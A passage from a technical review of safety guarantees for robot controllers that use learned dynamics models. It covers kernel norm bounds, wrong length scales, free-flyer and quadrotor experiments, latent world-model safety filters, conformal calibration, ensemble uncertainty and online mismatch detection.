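For $\gamma=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.01$, 64 functions are enough. The probability of staying safe is then at least $(1-\gamma)(1-\delta)$, or about 89% for $\delta=0.01$. This method performed better and was safer than existing algorithms in tests on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum.

The weak point is how the designer generates the random functions. In one illustration in the 2025 paper, each function is a sum of 500 kernels. Some coefficients are set to make the function fit the data, and the rest are drawn at random between −1 and 1. Before any data constrain it, such a sum has a norm of about 13, which would rise to about 26 if the coefficients ranged from −2 to 2. The designer therefore no longer has to guess $B$, but has to choose a coefficient range that strongly influences the estimate, especially when data are scarce.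 Drawing more random functions doesn't help if the true function is more irregular than they tend to be. Another alternative, conformal calibration, sets the width of the intervals from errors on held-out data.

### Wrong kernel hyperparameters

A value for $B$ only has meaning together with a particular kernel. The most important setting of a kernel is usually its length scale, the distance over which function values remain similar, and the same function has a different norm for each length scale. For example, the bump $e^{-x^2/2\ell^2}$ has norm 1 under a squared exponential kernel with length scale $\ell$. Under the same kernel with length scale $a\ell$, its norm is

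$$\left(a\sqrt{2-a^2}\right)^{-1/2}\quad\text{for } a<\sqrt2 ,$$

and infinite for larger $a$. If the designer's length scale is 42% too long, no value of $B$ is valid. If it is five times too short, the norm rises only to 1.9, although for a similar bump in nine variables it would rise to about 300.

Fiedler and colleagues also tested wrong length scales with Matérn kernels, which are less sensitive to this error. A length scale four times too long always leaves the norm finite, but for the Matérn kernel with $\nu=3/2$ it can multiply the norm by up to 8. SafeOpt kept the bound for the correct length scale, so the error had an effect similar to understating $B$. They report that 12.57% of all runs were unsafe, and that 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) were unsafe for the worst function. These figures are inconsistent, because the worst rate can't be lower than the average, but both are more than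 nine times the 1% limit.

With a length scale five times too short, they report a larger loss of performance but don't report how often runs were unsafe. In another test, the functions came from a Matérn kernel while the model used a squared exponential kernel with the same length scale. These functions have an infinite norm under the squared exponential kernel, so the assumption behind the confidence intervals failed completely, but performance barely changed. Each run evaluated a one-variable function only 20 times, which gave the intervals little time to become too narrow.

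Two earlier papers offer partial remedies. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) derive intervals that remain valid when the assumed kernel differs slightly from the true one, if the designer knows a bound on the difference. Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2022) use the data to compute a confidence region for the hyperparameters and derive an error bound that accounts for the whole region. Their guarantee assumes the unknown function is drawn from a Gaussian process whose kernel has a known form, so it covers a wrong length scale but not a wrong type of kernel.

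## Experiments on robots and with states learned from images

The true equations of a real robot are unknown, so hardware studies cannot compute the representation error. They instead report how well the robot flew, drove or stayed within its limits. These results depend on feedback, sensors and actuators as well as on the features.

### The spacecraft simulator on a granite table

Lew and colleagues tested their controller on a 16 kg free-flyer that floats on air bearings over a granite table. Eight gas thrusters push it, each with a force of at most 0.4 newtons. The table tilts slightly, some friction remains, the thrusters are imperfect, and the robot gets lighter as it uses gas.

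The training simulations included the tilt as a random constant force of up to 0.3 newtons along each axis, three quarters of the force the planner could use. A constant force is easy to represent because it needs only one extra feature, the constant 1. Friction is harder because it reverses with the direction of motion, which a weighted sum of forces cannot reproduce. The loss of gas is also harder because it changes the correct weights during a run, and the safety proof assumes they stay constant.

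In the run that Lew and colleagues analyse in detail, at first no plan to the goal passed the safety check. The robot drifted with almost no thrust to learn the tilt, then made two stronger movements to learn its mass and inertia. It then reached the goal without breaking a constraint. A controller that planned with the average weights hit obstacles, even with feedback.

Lew and colleagues report that their controller worked repeatedly in several obstacle fields, including once after the robot had grasped a payload. In two experiments, the robot continued to a second goal without exploring again. But they give neither the number of runs nor a success rate, so these tests cannot confirm the 90% guarantee. A robot that broke a constraint in 10% of its runs would still have a 59% chance of completing five runs without a violation. It would take 29 runs without a violation to rule out a violation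 rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence.

They attribute the failures to three causes. In some runs, noisy measurements and differences between simulation and reality misled the model during early exploration, and its weights swung widely. In others, the planner found no feasible trajectory, or the gas tanks were too empty to deliver the required force. In every failed run, the robot found no plan to the goal and kept exploring inside its safe starting region.

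These failures were harmless, but the proof does not explain why the first kind caused no harm. Wrong weights in the model can make an unsafe exploration plan look safe as easily as they can make a safe plan to the goal look unsafe. Among other remedies, Lew and colleagues suggest assuming more noise, so that the model learns more slowly. That would help early on, but it would not correct a systematic gap between the model and the true system.

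### Features learned in six winds

Flight in wind is a better test of features outside their training range. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) trained features for a 2.6 kg quadrotor on 12 minutes of flight, two in each of six steady winds from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. The features are the same for all winds, and only the weights differ.

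A drone leans into the wind, so a network can fit the training data by inferring the wind from the drone's tilt, and the weights then contribute little. To prevent this, O'Connell and colleagues trained a second network to predict the wind from the features and penalized the features when its predictions were accurate.

In flight, the controller subtracts the predicted wind force from its command and updates the weights according to

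$$\dot{\hat\theta} = -\lambda\hat\theta \;-\; P\phi^\top R^{-1}\left(\phi\hat\theta-y\right) \;+\; P\phi^\top s ,$$

where $\phi$ is now a matrix with one row per force component, $y$ is the measured wind force, and $s$ combines the errors in position and velocity. The first term pulls the weights towards zero, as sigma-modification does. The second reduces the error in the predicted force, and the third reduces the tracking error. The matrices $P$ and $R$ set the speed of learning. The update for $P$ allows for changing wind, so old data gradually lose their influence.

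The test path was a figure-eight, which the drone had not flown in training. The table shows the mean position error over six laps, in centimetres. The first controller has no wind model and corrects only for accumulated error. The second uses the same update law as Neural-Fly but with a constant feature, so it estimates only the current force.

| Wind (m/s) | No wind model | Constant feature | Features from another drone | Features from the same drone |
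|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 4.2 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| 8.5 (outside training) | 14.7 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| 12.1 (outside training) | 21.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| 8.5 ± 2.4, varying | 28.2 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 |

The learned features did best in every wind, even at twice the highest training speed. But their advantage over the constant feature shrank from 42% and 35% in the first two winds to 23% and 22% in the faster steady winds. A representation error that grows outside the training range would explain this, although the method's other sources of error, such as delays, may also matter more in strong wind. In the varying wind the advantage was 43%, probably because a constant feature always lags behind a changing force.

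### Why tracking tolerates inexact features

Unlike the safety theorem of Lew and colleagues, the stability theorem for Neural-Fly allows inexact features. If $r(t)$ is the gap between the true force and the best weighted sum of the features, the position error $e$ converges exponentially to a region with

$$\|e\| \le \sup_t\left[C_1\|r(t)\| + C_2\|\epsilon(t)\| + C_3\left(\lambda\|\theta(t)\|+\|\dot\theta(t)\|\right)\right].$$

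Here $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise, and the constants depend on the features and the controller's settings. Representation error enlarges the region, but the theorem still holds.

The last term helps explain why the robots did better than one would expect from the confidence-set theorems. Those theorems require one weight vector that works at every state, whereas this bound allows the weights to change over time. With a constant feature, one can choose weights that equal the true force at every instant. The gap $r$ is then zero, and the mismatch enters the bound through $\dot\theta$, the speed at which the force changes. A controller that updates its weights quickly can therefore follow a force that its features represent badly, and feedback corrects part of the remaining error.

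A safe planner cannot use this method, because weights that fit the present state may be wrong at the states it plans for. Forgetting old data also keeps the estimate from settling on wrong weights, but the confidence sets of Lew and colleagues assume that the weights are constant and that all data have equal influence.

### Adapting more than the last layer

Some successors of Neural-Fly adapt the features during flight as well as the weights. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) tested this on a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. In one test, the drone flew 7 cm above a box for part of the flight and 72 cm above the ground for the rest, so the extra lift near a surface came and went. The average tracking error was 14.4 cm without adaptation, 6.9 cm when only the weights adapted, and 6.4 cm when the features adapted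 too. In a wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 metres per second, the errors were 10.8, 9.8 and 8.8 cm. Adapting the features reduced the error by a further 7% in the first test and 10% in the wind test, where adapting the weights had reduced it by about as much.

Singh and Mukherjee compared learned features with sines and cosines on recorded flights from Neural-Fly. On average, the mean squared error of the learned features was 0.044 higher than that of sines and cosines for translation, but only 0.002 higher for translation and rotation together. They conclude that learned features become more competitive as the number of inputs grows.

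Adapting a whole network takes time. In the simulations of *Fast Online Adaptive Neural MPC via Meta-Learning* (2025), the adaptation ran about twice per second, while the rest of the controller ran over 250 times per second. Neural-Fly updates its weights in about 3 milliseconds on a cheap onboard computer.

*RAPTOR* (2025) trains a single recurrent network, which has a memory of recent events, to imitate 1,000 control policies. The network uses this memory to adapt to a new aircraft, and it flew ten different quadrotors. It does not fit a weighted sum of features in flight, so it has no equivalent of confidence sets for the weights.

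### Driving off road with adapted weights

An inaccurate model can cause an off-road vehicle to tip over. In *Meta-Learning Online Dynamics Model Adaptation in Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, Levy, Gibson and colleagues (2025) modified a full-size off-road vehicle and recorded 9.5 hours of autonomous driving on sand, mud, gravel and overgrown trails. Their model combines the physics of the vehicle with a network that corrects the predicted tyre forces.

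They adapt even less than the full last layer. Offline training produces several complete sets of last-layer weights. Five times per second during the drive, a Kalman filter (a recursive estimator for noisy data) updates only the mixture of these sets and a constant offset.

The vehicle drove three laps of a winding course in each run, with four runs per version. The prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after five seconds.

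| Average per run | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.88 m | 3.10 m |
| Average speed | 5.06 m/s | 5.84 m/s |
| Completion time | 155 s | 131 s |
| Times over the track limit | 8.0 | 3.3 |
| Times over the rollover limit | 13 | 3.8 |
| Time over the track limit | 5.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Time over the rollover limit | 6.6 s | 0.9 s |

The vehicle became faster and safer. Its prediction error fell from about 19% to about 11% of the distance covered in five seconds. But the adapting vehicle still broke a limit about seven times per run. The rollover limit is a minimum load on the wheels of each side, so the vehicle can break it without tipping over. The planner penalizes violations of the limits and weighs these penalties against progress, and Levy and colleagues do not prove a bound on violations. They also note that adaptation needs varied driving, since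 driving straight on flat ground provides little information about the terrain.

Their simulations are a harder test, because the simulator's physics differed from those of the real vehicle that supplied the training data. On a map with gentle slopes and many obstacles, adaptation reduced the average prediction error over 25 runs from 7.6 to 2.2 metres. But with adaptation the vehicle crossed the rollover limit 5.3 times per run instead of 3.6, although it spent slightly less time beyond the limit. Chance may explain the increase, but the large gain in average accuracy did not ensure fewer violations. On the steepest and most crowded map, features trained for adaptation gave no better predictions than ordinary ones (errors of 4.65 and 4.64 metres).

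### Average error and worst error

The confidence-set theorems bound the error at every allowed state and input, whereas a tracking test measures the average error along one path. In the 12.1 metres per second wind, Neural-Fly had a mean position error of 8.7 cm and a root-mean-square error of 9.4 cm. With those averages, the drone could have been 20 cm off course for up to 3.4 of the 38 seconds. O'Connell and colleagues also flew the drone through gates with a minimum clearance of about 10 cm, but only in winds of at most 4.9 metres per second, which is within the training range.

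The choice of tests also matters. Neural-Fly's fast winds were stronger than those in training but came from the same bank of fans. A gust from the side, or the edge of a building's wind shadow, could produce forces with a different dependence on the drone's motion. More laps of the same figure-eight would measure the average more precisely but would not test the effect of those forces. The lower bounds allow for hidden spikes that most physical systems don't have, so good results on ordinary tasks don't contradict them.

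### States learned from images

In the experiments so far, the robot's state is known, and only the features of that state may be wrong. A robot that works from camera images often has to learn the state too. A world model is a network that compresses the images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. World models are useful where engineers cannot write down the physics, such as how sweets might spill from an open bag.

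Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter on such a model. A classifier gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative if a failure is visible. The filter then approximates

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted next state after action $u$. $V$ is the worst margin on the best possible future path, so a negative value means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. If an action would bring $V$ close to zero or below, the filter replaces it with the safest available action. The filter reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with a controller trained by imitation. Nakamura and colleagues caution that even an exact solution would only assure safety in the robot's "representation of the world".

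That representation may lack a fact that decides safety. Suppose that two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$ produce the same images and therefore the same latent state. Any model that works from the latent state makes the same prediction for both, so its largest error is at least

$$\tfrac12\left|g(s_1,u)-g(s_2,u)\right| .$$

If wax looks the same at 60°C and at 75°C, any estimate of its temperature from an image is at least 7.5 degrees off in at least one of the two cases. Different weights, more features or more images of the same kind cannot reduce this minimum error.

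### Wax that a camera cannot measure

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested this in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, using a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. One version used an ordinary colour camera, and another added an infrared camera, which measures heat.

The filter that used both cameras lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while the filter that used only the colour camera failed to lift it in 17 of 20. The colour-only filter often intervened, but the action it had learned as safest left the pan on the hotplate. The 95% confidence interval for the two-camera filter's success rate still extends down to 80%.

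Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety each kind of image removes. The colour image removed 22%, the infrared image 80%, and both together 85%. A simple classifier on the colour images was still right 87% of the time, mostly because safe images were far more common. With equal weight on safe and unsafe images, its accuracy was 63%, where guessing gives 50%. A designer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss how little information about safety the colour images contain.

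In a simulation of the same problem, a vehicle heats up inside a hot region, but the colour image shows the damage only after it leaves. The filter trained on colour images learned to keep the vehicle in the hot region, where no damage became visible. When trained on infrared images, the filter learned to drive it out before it overheated.

Kim and colleagues then trained a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the new model had no more information about the current temperature (its colour images removed 15% of the uncertainty). The model had learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, but it had not learned when lifting was necessary, so its filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with an infrared camera.

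### An opaque bottle

A camera sometimes shows a failure clearly only after it has happened. In a second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Half of the 650 training trajectories used an empty bottle. For more than half of the movements that spilled rice, the camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20%. A model that also used a touch sensor in the robot's finger made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

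For a tilt that would certainly spill a full bottle, a well-calibrated camera model should predict about a 50% chance of a spill, because the images don't show whether the bottle is full. The lower predictions suggest that the model is poorly calibrated as well as missing information.

Kim and colleagues used the 50 recorded spills to set a stricter threshold for each model, meant to let through at most 12% of spills. In new trials with full bottles, each version spilled in 7 of 50 (14%). With empty bottles, where pouring is harmless, the version with touch allowed pouring in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%. The stricter threshold compensated for the camera-only version's lack of touch information, but it also stopped most harmless movements.

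A related filter, *AnySafe* (2025), lets the user specify a forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is running. With this filter, a real robot arm swept objects across a table without pushing them into the forbidden area. Such a filter can only enforce distinctions that the latent state preserves. Object positions are visible to a camera, so this task avoids the problem of the wax and the bottle.

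### Unfamiliar situations

A world model can also fail when the images contain all the necessary information but the training data do not cover the situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on data in which a simulated car never entered a certain forbidden zone. When the model predicted a path into the zone, the car in the predicted images suddenly jumped to a safe place. A filter that relies on such predictions will allow the path.

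The UNISafe method trains several networks to predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to agree where they have training data and disagree elsewhere. UNISafe counts strong disagreement as a failure, so the filter also steers away from situations that the training data doesn't cover. In the car simulation, when trained only on safe trajectories, it classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94%. This accuracy was very sensitive to the disagreement threshold and fell to 71% when the threshold was raised by 0.3.

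In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

| Version | Success without failure | Failure | Not finished | Share of actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Filter for known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

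UNISafe halved the failure rate, but one attempt in five still failed. It also replaced more than a third of all actions.

For the UNISafe experiment on a real robot arm playing Jenga, the model was trained on 720 trajectories, 90 of which ended in failure. Then 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse were replayed with a filter in place. UNISafe prevented more collapses than the filter for known failures. Replaying failures is a more demanding test than repeating ordinary tasks because each run would fail without intervention, but it covers only failures that have already been recorded.

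Seo and colleagues state that the complete filter has no formal safety guarantee. Their statistical guarantee covers only how often the method misclassifies familiar transitions as unfamiliar, and predictions can be wrong even in familiar situations. Disagreement between the networks would also be a poor warning for the hot wax. All the networks receive the same latent state, so with enough data they could agree on the same wrong temperature. UNISafe is designed to ignore uncertainty on which its networks agree, so that it doesn't stop the robot when outcomes are merely random, and they would all model the effect of a hidden temperature as randomness.

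## What held-out data and conformal calibration can certify

The repaired safety proofs work for any known $\Delta$, so designers need a value for it before the robot starts work. Testing the model on held-out data, which training did not use, can show that $\Delta$ is large, but cannot show that it is small without a further assumption. This is because $\Delta$ is a maximum over all allowed states and inputs, and the tests cover only some of them.

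In a noise-free simulator, designers can choose the weights that minimize the largest gap at the tested points, and that minimized gap is a lower bound on $\Delta$. For the cart whose drag grows with the square of its speed, tests at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 metres per second give a gap of 0.036, while the true $\Delta$ is 0.1. Tests at 0, 0.5 and 1 would give exactly 0.1, but the designers could not tell from the data that this was the true $\Delta$.

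### How often the error exceeds a limit

Suppose the designers set a limit on the prediction error, and none of 1,000 independent test points exceeds it. If the true exceedance rate were $p$, this would happen with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is below 5% for any $p$ above 0.3%. They can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3% under the test distribution. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would still have three exceedances on average. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any exceedance in such a run is below 10%, they would need about 28,000 test points without one, even if errors at different steps were independent.

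Errors at neighbouring steps of a trajectory usually aren't independent. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested a learned model of a four-legged robot on 10,000 recorded time steps but counted them as 20 independent trajectories of 400 steps. If none of 20 trajectories exceeds a limit, up to 14% of future ones might still exceed it. Similarly, 1,000 measurements taken with 20 payloads contain only 20 samples of the hidden parameters.

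A measured error also combines noise, estimation error and representation error. A planner must allow for all three, so designers can use the measured error as a margin. If they used it as $\Delta$ in the enlarged confidence set, they would count the noise twice.

### Turning samples into a maximum

A limit on how fast the error can change between samples turns a finite test into a bound on the maximum. Knuth, Chou and colleagues, in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, use the bound

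$$\max_{z\in D}\left\|f(z)-\hat f(z)\right\| \le L\,b+e ,$$

where $f$ is the true dynamics, $\hat f$ the learned model and $e$ the largest error at any sample. The distance $b$ is the furthest that any point of the region $D$ lies from its nearest sample, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how much the error can change per unit of distance. In their one-dimensional example, $L=0.192$, $b=0.363$ and $e=0.116$, so the error is at most 0.186 everywhere in the region. This is also an upper bound on $\Delta$ for that system, because the best weights do at least as well as the tested ones. The method requires noise-free dynamics, since noise can produce two different outputs for the same input.

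The number of samples grows quickly with dimension. Halving $b$ takes 16 times as many samples with four variables and 512 times as many with the free-flyer's nine. Zhao, He and Liu (2023), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, needed 2,516 samples for a simulated two-joint arm with four state variables. They kept this number low by limiting the joints to very slow speeds and sampling only one input per state, since their proof requires only one safe input per state. If the joints could move ten times as fast, the same spacing would take roughly 90,000 samples. For more complex simulated robots, they switched to an approximate model, which lost the guarantee but still cut violations to about 1% of the number under standard reinforcement learning.

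Zhao and colleagues treat the Lipschitz constants as known. Knuth and colleagues estimate them by drawing many batches of point pairs and recording the steepest slope in each batch. They fit a distribution with a finite upper endpoint to these slopes, and their estimate is that endpoint plus a margin. The stated probability that the estimate is high enough holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches. Their controller needs three such constants, so with 95% confidence in each, the safety guarantee holds with about 86% probability.

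Sampling can also miss a steep change in a small part of the region. If a loose cable affects one millionth of the region, there is a 98% chance that 10,000 random pairs include no point in the affected part.

### Conformal prediction step by step

Conformal prediction doesn't look for a maximum. It produces a margin that a new error will exceed only at a chosen rate, such as 5%:

1. Train the model and hold out 99 data points.
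2. Compute the model's error at each of these points and sort the errors.
3. Use the 95th smallest error as the margin.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old errors and the new one is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the margin. In general, for $n$ points and a miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the old error with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. A miss rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 points.

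The guarantee holds even if the model is wrong. Poor features only widen the margin, which is an advantage over a confidence set that assumes true weights exist. However, the 5% miss rate is an average over all situations. If fast movements make up 5% of the data, the model could miss on every one of them and still meet the target. The rate is also an average over calibration sets, and for a single set of 99 points it can easily range from 2% to 10%.

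In *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026) score each trajectory by its largest error. A margin that covers this score covers every step of the trajectory, so they don't have to add up miss rates over time. They also choose a higher-ranked score so that the guarantee applies to the particular margin they use. In a pendulum simulation with 200 calibration trajectories, they take the 196th smallest score instead of the 181st, which gives 90% confidence that at least 90% of new trajectories under the same controller stay within the margin.

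That pendulum directly tests feature mismatch. The model is a weighted sum of polynomial features up to degree three, although earlier work on the same pendulum used degree five. Without a margin, the controller failed to stabilize the pendulum as required. Even a margin calibrated only once worked well.

### When the margin changes the controller

The calibration data come from a controller that doesn't yet use the margin. Adding the margin changes the robot's behaviour, so the robot encounters different errors and the calibration data are no longer exchangeable with the new data.

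Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example with a control barrier function $h(x)$, which is zero or positive in the safe set. A filter changes the controller's inputs as little as possible while keeping $h$ from falling too fast near zero, and the margin tightens this limit. The model is $\dot x=u$, the true system is $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, and the state is safe while $x\ge0$. During calibration, $x$ starts between 0 and 1 and the controller always applies $u=-0.3$. Under the true dynamics $x$ grows, so every trajectory is safe.

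The 90% margin is 1.34, so the filter now requires $u\ge1.34-0.5x$. This pushes $x$ towards the boundary, not away from it as the model predicts, and every trajectory leaves the safe set within two seconds. The example is extreme, because the model has the wrong sign for the effect of the input, but it shows that a margin can be valid until the controller uses it.

Last-layer adaptation also complicates calibration because the weights, and therefore the errors, change with each observation. Designers could freeze the weights during each run and recalibrate between runs.

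To restore the guarantee, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues collect new calibration data after each update. They assume that changing the margin from $r_j$ to $r$ can change a trajectory's largest error by at most $\kappa|r-r_j|$. If $q_j$ is the newly calibrated margin, the next one is the smallest $r$ that satisfies

$$r\ge q_j+\kappa|r-r_j| .$$

For $\kappa<1/3$, the margins settle close to a fixed value if the calibration sets are large. The designers still have to assume something about the true system, because $\kappa$ depends on its Lipschitz constants. The theoretical value also grows exponentially with the length of a run.

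In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was for 90% of trajectories to stay within the margin. Calibrating once achieved 66.8%, recalibrating without the allowance for $\kappa$ achieved 87.2%, and the full method achieved 99.8%. All three kept every trajectory safe, so a margin that falls short of its coverage target doesn't necessarily lead to a collision.

### Adjusting the margin after each miss

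Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumption of exchangeable data. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\alpha$ in the calculation of the margin with a working value $\alpha_t$, and update it after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t) .$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets how fast $\alpha_t$ adjusts. With their values, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next interval. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

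If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. This keeps $\alpha_t$ within fixed limits, and Gibbs and Candès deduce that for any sequence of data

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\text{err}_t-\alpha\right|\le\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{\eta\,T} .$$

With $\alpha_1=0.1$, the guarantee allows at most 181 misses beyond the intended 10%. A run of 1,000 steps could therefore have 281 misses and still satisfy the guarantee, even if they all happen while the robot passes an obstacle. An infinitely wide interval is also a bigger problem for a robot than for forecasting stock volatility, one of the tested applications, because a planner with an infinite margin has no safe plan.

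Later versions respond faster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) adds bounds on short-term coverage, but these require the miss rate to depend smoothly on $\alpha_t$. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) changes how the method computes past errors, but still guarantees coverage only as a long-run average.

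Zhou and colleagues combined adaptive conformal prediction with control barrier functions in 2025. Their margin covers the error in the barrier condition, so it excludes model errors that don't affect safety. Their theorem states that the condition holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at each step. The proof relies on the formula for exchangeable data, but the adaptive update guarantees coverage only as a long-run average. With their setting of $\alpha=0.05$, even the stated guarantee would allow an average of 15 violations per 300-step episode.

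In simulation, the mobile robot hit no obstacle in ten learning processes of 50 episodes each, but it collided in a comparison run without the conformal margin. The result held for Gaussian processes, random features and quadrature features. At its closest approach, the robot cleared the obstacle by an average of only about 1% of the obstacle's radius.

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, applied the idea to SafeOpt, the tuning algorithm that needs a bound on the RKHS norm. Their version doesn't need the bound. Each unsafe trial widens the confidence intervals, and after too many the algorithm returns to settings already known to be safe. If the target rate of unsafe trials is 10% and safety measurements are noise-free, at most 10 of 100 trials are unsafe, whatever the true function is. With noisy measurements,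 this limit holds with a chosen probability. The target cannot be zero, so the method suits machines on which an unsafe trial does little harm.

The methods in this section guarantee quite different things:

| Method | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Independent points from the conditions of use | Limit on the rate of large errors |
| Knuth and colleagues | Correct Lipschitz constants, no noise | Error never exceeds the bound in the region |
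| Conformal margin for single steps | Exchangeable data | Average rate of large errors |
| Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues | New data after each update, known $\kappa$ | No violation during a run, with a set probability |
| Gibbs and Candès | None about the data | Long-run average rate of misses |
| Zhang and colleagues | Known safe settings to return to | Cap on the share of unsafe trials |

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) uses an adaptive margin for robots with unknown parameters such as mass. It acknowledges that guaranteeing a violation rate of zero would require complete knowledge of the dynamics.

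### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Many designers estimate the error without calibration, by training several models and measuring how much their predictions differ. In *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024) multiply the standard deviation of an ensemble's predictions by a constant and compute a safe set for all errors up to that size. Their lemma guarantees safety if the true error stays within this bound at every state. They call the uncertainty measure heuristic, so the lemma's condition remains an assumption.

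If the members share frozen features, their disagreement cannot reveal $\Delta$. In the earlier example of fitting a line to a curve, lines fitted to different sets of 10,000 observations would typically differ by less than 0.01 at $x=1$, but all would be about 0.125 too low.

Ensembles of whole networks can have the same problem. In an experiment in *Position* (2025), an ensemble with a systematic bias had a low estimate of model uncertainty, and the bias was included in its noise estimate instead. *JUCAL* (2026) argues that this error disappears when the models are expressive enough, but a controller with frozen features can't make its model more expressive during a run. Including the bias in the noise estimate does widen the tube, but not by enough if the planner draws the noise independently at each step.

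*Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves for classifiers that the spread of a calibrated model's predictions cannot encode bias, but argues that users can still trust such a model locally. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) shows that where the data don't determine the prediction, disagreement among networks reflects their random starting weights. The scale of those weights is a training setting, so the disagreement can be too large or too small by any factor.

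Singh measured how much ensemble disagreement understates error on the four-legged robot. The published model is an ensemble of five members that share one recurrent network, so 89% of their parameters are identical. Disagreement correlated well with error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps. But even for a single step, the average error was 8.3 times the disagreement. An interval of one standard deviation should contain 68% of errors, but it contained 16% at one step and 4.6% over 100 steps. Training the members independently nearly halved the ratio of error to disagreement over 100 steps, but the intervals were still too narrow.

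Singh then rescaled the published model's disagreement, fitting a separate factor for each forecast length on nine recordings and testing on the tenth. This corrected the intervals of one standard deviation, but intervals of two standard deviations still covered only 84% of errors over 100 steps instead of 95%. The model's training data may also have included all ten recordings. For models that Singh trained, rescaling gave mixed results on recordings not used to train them.

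Disagreement may not even rank errors correctly away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.68 between disagreement and error in situations typical of the task, but only 0.03 under random actions. Disagreement can therefore help a robot choose where to explore, but designers would need to check it in the conditions of use before treating it as a bound on the error.

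### Detecting mismatch during a run

A robot can also compare its predictions with what happens and stop relying on the model if the two differ too often. A separate test at each step would raise many false alarms, since a margin with a 5% miss rate should miss about 50 times in 1,000 steps.

A running score solves this problem. It starts at 1 and is multiplied by 4.8 after each miss and by 0.8 after each hit. If the miss rate is 5%, the expected factor is $0.05\times4.8+0.95\times0.8=1$, so the score does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the run. If the real miss rate is 30%, the score typically reaches 20 after about ten steps. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would require factors closer to 1 and more data.

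This test covers only the states the robot visits. Last-layer adaptation can hide the mismatch at those states by fitting the weights to recent data. The model can then pass the test and still be badly wrong elsewhere, as with the line fitted to a curve.

An alarm also has to come early enough to leave room for braking. At its speed limit of 0.2 metres per second, the free-flyer covers 6 metres in the ten three-second steps before the alarm, then needs 3.3 to 8 metres to brake. At a quarter of that speed, it would cover 1.5 metres before the alarm and need at most 0.5 metres to brake.

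After an alarm, the robot can switch to a backup controller. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2025), cited by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, combine the detection of unfamiliar situations with safe fallback controllers. The backup must be safe without the learned model. The free-flyer of Lew and colleagues has such a backup only inside the starting region $\mathcal X_0$. If the alarm comes halfway through a plan, the robot has to return to $\mathcal X_0$ along a path that the planner checked with the learned model, even though the alarm is evidence that the model may be wrong. Designers could require that, at every point in a plan, the robot can carry out a stopping manoeuvre that works for the heaviest payload and the largest plausible force.

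### Relearning the features

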